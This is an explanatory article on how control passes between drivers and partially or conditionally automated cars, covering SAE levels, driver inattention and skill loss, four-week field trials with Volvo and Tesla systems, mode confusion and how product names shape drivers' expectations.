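# Handing Control Between People and AI Assistance That Grows Step by Step

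## What a transfer of control is and how driving assistance has grown

In a transfer of control, all or part of a task passes from a person to an automatic system or back. In a car, this happens when a driver switches on cruise control, when a steering aid shuts off on a road without lane markings, and when an alert prompts a driver who is reading to take the wheel again. Software on phones and computers raises a similar problem as it moves from suggesting actions to carrying them out. Much of the research concerns road vehicles, where assistance has arrived in steps, most of which have so far left the driver with part of the work.

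Suppose a car is steering and braking by itself at 60 km/h in a motorway queue while its driver reads a message on a phone. A chime sounds and a screen turns orange because a tunnel lies ahead and the system cannot drive in tunnels. The driver looks up after one second. By three seconds, the driver has put the phone on the passenger seat and seen the car in front, but not the motorcycle coming up between the lanes. The driver checks the mirror and sees the motorcycle at five seconds, and the screen turns red at six. At seven seconds, with both hands on the wheel, the driver presses two buttons with the thumbs. The screen turns white, and the driver is now in control. The car has travelled nearly 120 metres since the chime.

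The timings are invented, but the colours, the buttons and the treatment of tunnels come from an experiment on Dutch roads that Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues describe in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* In November 2024 they seated professional driving assessors in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a dummy steering wheel and a live picture of the road, while a hidden driver imitated an automated system. One of the assessors, thinking aloud, was content with the car's own lane but asked "what are the lanes to my left and right doing". A driver who has just looked up needs time to answer that, but the buttons work even if the driver doesn't yet know.

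### Steering, speed and watching the road

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road. It models steering and speed control with switches, one for the driver and one for the automation, whose settings show who is doing each task at any moment. For watching the road, it uses a number, alpha, to represent the driver's attention, from 0 (asleep at the wheel) to 1 (fully aware of what is going on). This difference matters in a transfer of control because steering can change hands in an instant, but the driver's attention usually takes longer to shift.

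Ordinary cruise control takes over the smallest part of this work. It holds a set speed, and the driver still brakes for slower traffic. Adaptive cruise control also keeps a distance from the car ahead, so the system does most of the accelerating and braking. Lane centring adds steering. With both running, the driver has little to do with their hands and feet, but alpha should still be 1.

With hands-free driving, drivers can let go of the wheel but must still watch the road. Mercedes plans to introduce such a system on approved American highways in spring 2027. DeMattia writes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that it will work at up to 85 mph, change lanes, overtake, merge and take off-ramps. A companion system for city streets can drive from starting point to destination, but the driver must keep both hands on the wheel and supervise directly.

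Eyes-off driving gives the system the last of the three tasks. Mercedes designed Drive Pilot mainly for stop-and-go motorway traffic, and Fortune (2021) reported that German law would allow its users to take their eyes off the road in those conditions. Drivers using earlier assistance systems must keep watching the road.

### The SAE levels and the operating domain

Engineers and regulators usually describe this progression with six levels, which the engineering society SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

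| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System, under set conditions | System | Driver, on request |
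| 4, high automation | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

The "set conditions" are the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances engineers designed it for. Drive Pilot's domain in the United States was very small. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the system worked on specific stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Heavy rain, nightfall or a clearing traffic jam would take the car outside that domain. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, point out that availability therefore changes within a single trip, and that a software update can change it overnight. Both kinds of change can easily confuse a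 driver about what the car will do.

Going from level 2 to level 3 changes the person's job more than any other step. A level 2 driver has handed over two tasks but must still do the third, watching, without a break. Only at level 3 may the driver stop watching but still have to come back when the system sends a takeover request, its signal to resume control. Shift Magazine (2019), in its plain-language version of the levels, describes human and robot as able to "exchange responsibility for the driving task". At level 4 the driver no longer has to come back, because the system must cope with its own limits. The difference between levels 3 and 4 evidently needed explaining, since SAE International's announcement of the 2021 revision listed a clearer distinction between them as one of the main changes.

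Car makers have found level 3 hard to sell. S&P Global (2026) described options in Germany that cost €6,000 to €7,000, were of limited use and regularly deactivated themselves, returning control to the driver. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make level 3 profitable. The renewed 7 Series does not offer it, though *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that development continues. Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot. Its spokesperson Tobias Mueller said the company expected a system with much more benefit to customers within two or three years, InsideEVs reported. General Motors still plans to introduce eyes-off highway driving, possibly from 2028, according to *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (EconoTimes, 2026).

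Driver assistance keeps taking on more tasks, as the German trade journal Autohaus noted in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. For now, much of this growth is happening within level 2, where the car does more each year but the driver still has the same duty to watch.

### What drivers should do and what they are doing

A level describes a design and the conduct that goes with it, but not what a particular driver is doing at a particular moment. This was Lu and colleagues' main objection to the official schemes, and they proposed "driving states" that record who is actually steering, controlling speed and watching. For example, two people may be driving identical level 2 cars with steering and speed both automated. One watches the road throughout, which is State 3 in their numbering, while the other keeps glancing at a phone, which is State 4. If the second driver stops looking up at all, the driver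 and car are in State 5, even though the level is the same, no one has pressed anything, and the car may not have detected the change.

For this reason, Lu and colleagues distinguish transfers of control from changes in monitoring. A change in monitoring can happen silently, and it largely determines how hard the next transfer will be.

The Dutch experiment shows the opposite mismatch. The car imitated a level 3 system, which in principle lets drivers turn their attention elsewhere, yet the eight assessors whose recordings Bazilinskyy and colleagues could analyse generally stayed attentive. There were 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take control, and the assessors also took control 43 times without a request. The paper concludes that this blurs the distinction between levels 2 and 3. That conclusion seems too strong, because the experimenters had told participants that their primary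 task was to monitor the system and to step in whenever they felt it necessary, and the participants assess driving for a living. The study does show that a level 3 label alone does not make drivers stop paying attention.

Canellas and Haga (2020) went further in *Unsafe At Any Level*, calling the levels a liability for the design and regulation of autonomous vehicles. The levels are still useful as shorthand for what a manufacturer promises and what a driver must do in return, but problems arise when people use them to describe behaviour.

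### Who starts the transfer and who ends up driving

Two questions sort transfers of control into four kinds: who starts the transfer, and who is in control afterwards?

- The driver starts it and the driver ends up in control. Someone switches off adaptive cruise control before a motorway exit.
- The driver starts it and the system ends up in control. Someone switches adaptive cruise control on.
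- The system starts it and the driver ends up in control. This is the takeover request before the tunnel.
- The system starts it and the system ends up in control. A driver fails to react to stopped traffic and automatic emergency braking cuts in.

Lu and colleagues add a third question, whether the transfer is optional or mandatory. A driver may choose to switch off cruise control, or may have to because it has failed to detect an obstacle. In their account, software has no such preferences and acts only on rules, so they treat every system-initiated transfer as mandatory, which gives six types in all.

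The scheme is useful in practice because it shows when a transfer needs preparation. A driver who decides to take the wheel is usually ready for it, and an emergency brake activates only when its own conditions are met. But when one party starts the transfer and the other receives control, the receiver may not be ready. Lu and colleagues therefore want whoever holds control to check first that the other can drive, and to prepare them for it. This applies to people too, since a driver who turns on an assistance system in snow is handing control to something that drives less well than they do.

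One common rule fits badly with that advice. Some traffic jam assistants switch off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. The rule is meant to keep drivers involved, but it also returns control to a driver who has just given some evidence of not being ready for it.

The scheme covers only completed transfers, a gap its creators acknowledge. They say a failed or merely intended transfer is hard to define formally. A takeover request that the driver never notices is therefore not a transfer in their sense, although a safety engineer would worry about exactly that event. The SAE levels cover only sustained automation, so they leave out momentary interventions such as emergency braking, which the four kinds include.

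### The argument over partial automation

Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) argued in *The challenges of partially automated driving* that incomplete automation brings difficulties of its own. A step of assistance may therefore not make driving safer, even if it takes over some work that people do imperfectly. Norman, a cognitive scientist and design researcher, holds that the move from manual to full automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete. He traces the argument to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983.

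Serious trouble on the road is rare. American drivers suffered roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014. A system that handles nearly everything will therefore seldom need the driver's help, and people stop paying attention when nothing requires it. Yet the law requires them to be ready to take over immediately. Norman (2016) estimated that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong and work out what, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 300 metres. Airline pilots can take minutes to do the same, but at cruising altitude they have that long. Norman called the requirement that drivers stand ready "very misguided".

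The 10 seconds include the time a driver takes to notice the problem unaided, which an alert can shorten, so the figure does not apply to every takeover. The argument also assumes that the driver has handed over continuous work. Emergency braking intervenes only for a moment while the driver keeps driving, so the driver's attention has much less opportunity to drift.

Many car makers took the opposite view. Electronic Design's *How Automakers Handle Handoffs to Self-Driving Cars* reported that they believed the "mushy middle" of automation, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls it, can improve highway safety and teach them about the technology. When Audi announced the A8 in 2017, it planned to give drivers eight to ten seconds to respond to alerts before the car tightened the seat belt and pulsed the brakes. Ford and Volvo had instead announced that they would aim for higher levels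 of automation.

A better argument for the middle levels than the manufacturers' own starts from the fact that people driving by themselves get tired, distracted and ill, so comparing assistance with a perfectly alert driver overstates how safely people drive. Van Nes and colleagues accept nearly all of the human-factors worries, including that automation pushes people into a standby role they are bad at. They still see considerable safety potential in combining driver and system, because each can cover for the other's lapses. To improve safety, a feature has to prevent more crashes while it is working than it causes when it stops, and the number it causes depends heavily on how the transfer goes. Showing that a particular car's feature does this requires evidence beyond Norman's arithmetic or the manufacturers' confidence.

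### When a transfer is seamless

Designers often call a good transfer "seamless". The word is useful only if some transfers don't qualify, and three tests make it possible to rule those out.

During a transfer of control, the vehicle must stay stable, without swerving, lurching or drifting across the lane. At every moment, a driver or a system must be steering, controlling speed and watching the road, though legal responsibility for a crash is a separate matter. The driver should expect the change and know what it involves, and the driver's condition and actions should be ones the system is designed to handle.

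A transfer can do well on one test and badly on another. Emergency braking jolts the car and startles the driver, but most people would want it anyway because the system taking over can brake well. A driver who grabs the wheel at a red alert and swerves leaves no gap in control but unsettles the car.

The opposite case is easier to miss. A lane-centring system might lose the markings on a straight road and switch itself off, with only a small icon turning grey to show it. The wheels already point forward, so the car holds its lane for a few more seconds, and the driver feels no change and assumes the system is still steering. Both steering switches in the model of Lu and colleagues are now off, which they do not count as a driving state because neither the driver nor the automation is performing the task. The ride stays smooth until the road bends, so a jolt when the system switched off would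 have been better for the driver.

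## How people lose readiness while the system drives

When drivers steer by hand, each small correction gives them some sense of where the lane is going, how hard the wind is blowing and how the car responds to the wheel. If they stop looking at the road, they soon drift. Lane centring makes these corrections for them, but they still have to watch the road.

### From idle hands to a clumsy return

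With less to do, drivers look at the road less, and what they know about the traffic goes out of date. If a driver reads a phone for four seconds, a van approaching from behind in the next lane, travelling 20 km/h faster, gains 22 metres. That may be enough to move it out of the mirror and into the blind spot. The driver then has to find the van before deciding whether to change lanes, which delays the decision. The driver may also steer roughly, having not felt the car respond for some time.

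Researchers describe such a driver as out of the loop. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) uses Endsley and Kiris's definition, in which the person has lost at least one of the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Missing the van is a failure of perception, which also impairs understanding and projection.

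Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helps with decisions or makes them. They let the program fail and measured how long people took to decide for themselves afterward. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working through the choices to passively following them. The experiment measured decisions, not steering, so it can't be used to estimate how many seconds a driver would be delayed on a motorway. But if the explanation is right, a driver can watch the road and still be partly out of the loop.

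*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four harmful effects of being out of the loop: lapses of vigilance, too much trust in the computer, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill. All four do more damage when the automation fails than when it works. One example is a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in an engine. The autopilot compensated with the controls, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

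The same paper also has evidence in favour of assistance. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, with the work divided between person and computer in ten ways. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out, and let the most through when they did everything by hand. Automation can therefore improve ordinary performance and still leave people poorly prepared to take over when it stops.

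*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants, gives the classic explanation of why taking back control is so hard. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The rest usually includes taking over when the process goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because the situation is abnormal, but has had less practice than someone who controls the plant by hand all day.

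Bainbridge also notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from automatic control at once does not have that time and has to act on very little information. A driver returning to the wheel is in the same position, with seconds to learn what they would have picked up over the previous few kilometres if they had been driving.

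Norman's warning about nearly complete automation, which *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) echoes, applies to the driver's practice as well as their attention. An upgrade to a level 2 car that halves the number of interventions also halves the driver's practice at them. The driver still has to handle the remaining ones, which are likely to be harder.

### What happens within minutes

Attention fades first. Drawing on vigilance experiments published by Mackworth in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Laboratory evidence for this decline is strong, and Gouraud and colleagues cite several later studies that agree. The half-hour figure is less useful as a limit for drivers, because a motorway offers more to look at than a nearly static display and drivers vary in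 how tired or bored they are when they set out.

In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gouraud and colleagues recount, people without pilot training worked on a flight simulation that involved tracking a target, managing fuel and watching for system faults. They caught over 70 per cent of the faults when they watched for them without automation. They caught substantially fewer when automation watched for faults and they were busy with the other two jobs. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job.

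So it matters a great deal whether people have something else to attend to. A level 2 driver is supposed to watch only the road, which resembles the easier condition, but many drivers also do something else, such as using a phone or eating breakfast.

The mind can wander even without a phone. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to landing in a simulator and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. When the pilots had more automation and didn't need to interact with it, they thought more about unrelated matters, although they could have used the time to plan ahead. This evidence is useful because the participants were professionals doing a familiar job. People driving by hand may not be fully attentive either, since studies reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues found that minds wander between 24 and 60 per cent of the time across a range of activities.

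Drowsiness can build up over the same period, but it is distinct from inattention. A driver who is wide awake may be thinking about work, and one who is looking straight ahead may be close to sleep. The experiments on fault detection and wandering thoughts do not show how quickly a supervising driver becomes sleepy.

### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Trust and habit take longer to develop, so a short simulator session will miss them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore lent people cars for four weeks and filmed them driving. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compares how 29 people behaved with Pilot Assist, with adaptive cruise control alone and with neither.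 Pilot Assist is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

The volunteers lived around Boston, drove one of two 2017 Volvo S90s as if it were their own, and used the assistance when they liked. Analysts coded the video for having both hands off the wheel and for visual-manual distraction, which covered handling a phone, using the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming, and reaching for or handling objects. They kept only driving on motorway-type roads, at speeds above 25 mph, with video clear enough to code, which left about 139 hours and 8,600 miles.

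Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The full results are in the manuscript version, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). The percentages below are the share of driving time that involved visual-manual distraction.

| Group | Pilot Assist software | Weeks 1–2, by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
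|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Original | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | Steering stays on in more places | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | As B, with stronger hands-on warnings | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight their distraction with the system had more than tripled. Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarised the result as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups. That is accurate for group C throughout, but for groups A and B only in the later weeks. Even then, group A's difference from manual driving was small enough that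 it could be due to chance.

Group A handled phones more and took both hands off the wheel, while Group B almost never let go of it but spent far more time on things like eating and grooming. Adaptive cruise control alone had smaller and less consistent effects, which fits the idea that steering keeps drivers involved.

Reagan and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of software, recruitment and training on group C's behaviour. Group C had newer software, whose lane centring dropped out less often than the original. The researchers had also changed their recruitment, requiring group C's drivers to cover at least 100 miles of highway a week. They stressed the benefits of the assistance when training group C, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Group B's drivers also had the improved lane centring but hardly used it, which is evidence against the software alone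 explaining group C's behaviour.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported the project's most widely quoted finding, that after a month drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. IIHS later found errors in the video coding, had all the Volvo footage recoded and changed the figure to 17. The correction describes this as a comparison with the start of the study, but in the later manuscript the 17-fold increase in odds is relative to manual driving in the same two weeks. Compared with the drivers' own first two weeks with the system, the increase is about tenfold.

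Both figures are less certain than they sound. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the results for these ten drivers, group A, so the later work adds only two new groups. In the second fortnight, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 0.6 per cent when driving manually. They had only an hour of usable Pilot Assist driving between them, so the 6.2 per cent amounts to less than four minutes. The statistical range around the 17 runs from about 3 to 88, so the direction of the change is believable but its size is very uncertain.

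Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so mainly on quiet stretches, where they might have eaten at the wheel anyway, the road explains part of the difference from manual driving. Group C provides the best evidence in the trial because it has nearly 26 hours with Pilot Assist, but it includes only nine drivers, all frequent highway users.

In work discussed by Reagan and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on set routes before and after six weeks with partial automation. After the six weeks, workload was higher with the automation than without it, although on the simpler interstate it had fallen since the first test. These results only partly fit the idea that drivers steadily relax as they use automation. Supervising a car in complicated traffic may be hard work even for people used to the system, and habit probably has the most effect where the driving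 is easy.

### Four weeks with Tesla's Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to a car's attempts to keep them attentive. They gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot at that time measured attention by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed an icon of two hands and a flashing blue light, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

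Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage. These first-stage warnings lasted about three seconds on average, usually until the driver nudged the wheel. About half came while the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning alone did not prove inattention.

Most of the drivers seem to have quickly learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated. From the first week to the fourth, first-stage warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, but a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

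Drivers used that knowledge in less encouraging ways. The researchers coded behaviour from ten seconds before each first-stage warning until ten seconds after it. By the fourth week, the share of this time that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display had risen by 9 points. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel no faster than before, at a little under three seconds, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the warning ended.

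Nudging the wheel in three seconds doesn't show that a driver could take over the car that quickly. The nudge satisfies the system but requires no knowledge of the traffic. During first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 per cent, mostly because they were looking at the central display, where the warning was.

The trial had no comparison with manual driving, so it can't show that Autopilot made these people more distracted. It also covered only the moments around warnings, and in about a third of the first-stage cases the researchers could not code where the driver was looking, for reasons such as darkness or sunglasses. The evidence for learning is better, because the changes appear across thousands of warnings and several kinds of behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also see some hope in the results, since drivers who adapt this readily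 to a system's rules could develop better habits under better rules. Cars that monitor the driver's eyes with cameras require different behaviour from cars with a sensor that responds to a nudge.

### What happens over years

Loss of skill is the slowest change, and the case that it happens to drivers rests mainly on argument. Bainbridge points to studies of operators moving an industrial process to a new level. Experienced operators got there smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate when unused, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched the process for years may perform like a beginner. Similarly, a driver who is out of practice might turn the wheel too far when avoiding something and then have to correct the swerve.

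Those studies compared two kinds of operator rather than following the same people as their skills faded, so they show what lost skill might look like but not how fast a driver would lose it. A four-week trial can't show that either. The Volvo drivers also did more than three-fifths of their motorway driving without assistance, so they still got a good deal of practice.

The concern is more serious for people who learn to drive when most cars already steer themselves. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Everyday manual driving gives motorists some of the same practice, but it prepares them poorly for emergencies because most journeys contain none.

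Some operators saw for themselves the value of staying in practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Whether distraction turns into crashes

The IIHS and AgeLab trials measured distraction and covered far too few miles to measure deaths. At the 2014 US road death rate, researchers would have to repeat both trials nearly 5,000 times to expect a single death. Any conclusion about crashes therefore also needs evidence of how distraction affects crash risk.

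Distraction makes crashes more likely when people drive by hand, but more distraction with partial automation may not mean more crashes, because looking away may be less dangerous then. Reagan and colleagues think that, other things being equal, eating or using a screen should be safer when the car is holding its lane and distance, though they note that this had not been demonstrated. Drivers in Group C were distracted about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it, so each distracted second would have to be about half as risky with it for the total risk from distraction to stay the same.

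That might hold while the system is working, but it is much less likely to hold when the system fails. In a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues, drivers using partial automation took up other tasks and then did not recover when the system failed unexpectedly, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for a failure. A distraction rate doesn't measure how often a system fails like this, or how often its steady control prevents a mistake.

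Crash investigations show how partial automation can fail, but not how often. Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every probe of a fatal crash with partial automation that IIHS had seen. But investigators start with cars that have crashed, so they don't see the inattentive drivers who got home safely or the crashes that assistance prevented.

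IIHS reported in 2020 that field tests suggested adaptive cruise control might have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Neither field tests nor an analysis of insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. This is a reason not to assume that automated steering makes up for the distraction that comes with it, though it isn't evidence of harm. In 2024, Reagan and colleagues still considered it unclear whether partial automation made drivers safer, partly because only about 4 per cent of registered American vehicles had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring in 2022.

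A simple count of crashes per mile would also make the technology look safer than it is. Drivers use it mostly on limited-access highways, which Mueller and colleagues point out have the lowest fatal crash rates of any driving environment. A fair comparison would need similar drivers on similar roads, with emergency braking fitted to both sets of cars so that its benefits aren't attributed to lane centring.

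Both trials also used older cars, whose systems required hands on the wheel and detected them through steering movement. Their distraction rates may not apply to newer hands-free systems that check where the driver is looking, and hands-free driving could make drivers slower to return to the wheel. Reagan and colleagues raise this concern about how long people take to resume control, citing road research by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) on what drivers did when a hands-free system switched itself off.

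## What driver and system need to know about each other

Drivers who have stopped paying attention to the road need to catch up on what the traffic is doing before they can drive well. The car's sensors have been tracking the traffic, so the car could help, but only if it presents what it has detected in a form the driver can use quickly. The system also needs some evidence of whether the driver has caught up.

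### Two flows of information

Suppose a driver is supervising a car that steers itself along the left lane of a motorway, and roadworks close that lane 600 metres ahead. The driver needs to know that the automatic steering is on, whether the car has detected the cones, and whether it will merge or stop. It would also help to know that the system works poorly, and may fail, where temporary yellow lines are painted over white ones.

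The system needs information about the driver too. The driver may intend to leave at the exit before the roadworks, may not have noticed the cones, or may be too tired to steer through a narrow lane. The system cannot reliably infer any of this from a hand on the wheel.

In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), participants rated after each automated drive whether they understood the car's behaviour and whether it "understood my intentions during the driving task". The questions are separate because a driver can understand how a car behaves even if it doesn't respond to what they want. But the ratings record impressions, and a driver may feel understood when the car did what they wanted by coincidence.

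Drivers often start a journey with poor knowledge of their car's automation. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Do I have it?* that many misjudge which automated features their car has. In an evidence review for the UK Department for Transport, Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) found that drivers had a limited understanding of what level 2 systems can do and of their own responsibilities when using them.

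### What working together requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what people and machines need in order to work together. It defines joint activity as work in which each party's actions depend on the other's. The parties have to agree to work together, and they then need common ground, mutual predictability and the ability to redirect each other.

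Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and can rely on each other to have. A driver and a car may both have detected the same cyclist but still lack common ground. If the driver can't tell that the car has detected the cyclist, the driver may brake anyway. A cyclist symbol on the display would show the driver that the car has detected the cyclist, but the car would still need evidence that the driver had seen the cyclist.

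The driver and the system also need to be predictable to each other. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) simulated a level 3 car overtaking a parked vehicle on a two-lane street with oncoming traffic. They were interested in drivers who override the system without being asked to take over, and they warn that this could itself be a risk. For example, the system may have chosen a gap that is long enough if the car keeps its speed. A driver who doesn't expect the manoeuvre might brake halfway through and leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

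Drivers can redirect most systems by braking, steering or cancelling a lane change, and a system can redirect the driver with a takeover request. Which one can override the other depends on the function. *Beyond Levels of Driving Automation* (Huang, Jin and Lo, 2025) proposes three roles for a car's software. An "Advisor" only gives information. A "Co-Pilot" shares control, and the driver can override it at any time. A "Guardian" steps in to prevent a crash and can override the driver. Drivers would need to know which role is active, because the same push on the pedal could have different results. Huang and colleagues report that people found the three roles equally useful and satisfying in preliminary work with e-scooter designs, but this isn't evidence about road safety.

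Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, applied ideas about teamwork to an automated assistant that exchanges messages with the driver throughout a journey. The thesis draws on shift handovers in high-risk work, where one useful technique is for both sides to share information in conversation. A nurse starting a shift can ask the departing nurse what a puzzling note means, but a driver who hears a takeover chime usually can't ask the car anything.

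The comparison with human teams has limits. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation existing or foreseeable at the time could agree to work together as fully as people do. Their requirements are most useful as a list of places where misunderstandings might arise. Experiments are needed to test whether meeting them makes driving safer.

### Mode confusion, from the cockpit to the road

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problems that modes caused airline pilots, notably in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Unlike simpler devices, which changed mode only when the user told them to, flight computers could also change mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a set altitude. Pilots therefore had to keep track of changes they had not made.

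The Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people, had two descent modes that looked similar. Pilots used the same knob to set the descent as an angle or as a vertical speed. In one mode, "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, and in the other, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At approach speed, an angle of 3.3 degrees takes an aircraft down at only about 800 feet per minute. The investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but thought the crew had probably confused the modes or set the wrong value.

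Huang and colleagues give the simplest example from the road, a driver who does other tasks while using a level 2 system. This driver has the wrong idea of the system from the start. A driver can also start with the right idea and miss a change, as in the following invented example.

A car has two level 2 modes. Both keep it in the centre of the lane, but one lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, while the other requires them to hold the wheel. The car is travelling at 110 km/h in the hands-free mode, and the driver is watching the road with both hands in their lap.

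1. The mapped stretch ends and the car changes to the hands-required mode. A steering-wheel symbol turns from blue to green, and a small pair of hands appears beside it. The driver is watching a lorry join the motorway and misses the change. The steering feels the same as before.
2. Five seconds later, the driver glances at the display, sees that the steering-wheel symbol is still lit and looks back at the lorry. The driver is right that the car is steering, but wrong about whether it needs their hands.
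3. After 12 seconds and nearly 370 metres, a warning tells the driver to hold the wheel. The driver takes it and steers slightly away from the lorry.
4. The driver lets go again, believing that the car will carry on steering. In this car, the driver's own steering has switched lane centring off, so no one is steering.

The last mistake is easy to make because manufacturers have chosen different rules. Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. At the time, lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane in Ford and Nissan cars, but not in Tesla and General Motors cars. Someone who changed from a Ford to a Tesla could therefore wrongly expect lane centring to stay on while they steered.

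Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, found mode confusion around transitions in an on-road study of a car with several levels of automation. The thesis also includes an online survey about which driving tasks the driver and the system would each handle after the driver intervened. In some scenarios no single answer dominated, so designers can't count on one rule seeming obvious to everyone.

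The mistakes in the example also need different remedies. A message before the mapped stretch ended, or a change the driver could feel, might have prevented the first mistake. The car could also keep the hands-free mode running until it detected hands on the wheel, provided it started prompting the driver early enough. Drivers would still not know what happens to lane centring after they turn the wheel, and a rule shared across manufacturers would help more with that.

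### What product names lead drivers to expect

Many people know a system's name before they know anything else about it. In a survey that IIHS published in 2019, more than 2,000 drivers were told the names of level 2 systems but not the makes of car. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. No more than 33 per cent thought so for any of the other four names, which included Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. The names therefore seem to have led people to overestimate some systems and underestimate others, though Autopilot was already famous, and respondents may have been thinking of news reports or videos rather than the word itself.

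The effect of advertising is harder to isolate. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) introduced 90 people to the same partial automation system under one of two invented names. The introduction to "AutonoDrive" emphasized convenience and what the system could do, while the introduction to "DriveAssist" emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both were factually accurate, but the AutonoDrive group thought the system could do more. Because the name and the tone changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It suggests, though, that an advertisement could mislead drivers without containing a false statement. In the four-week Volvo trial, the most distracted group had also heard more about the benefits of the assistance, but it differed from the other groups in several other ways.

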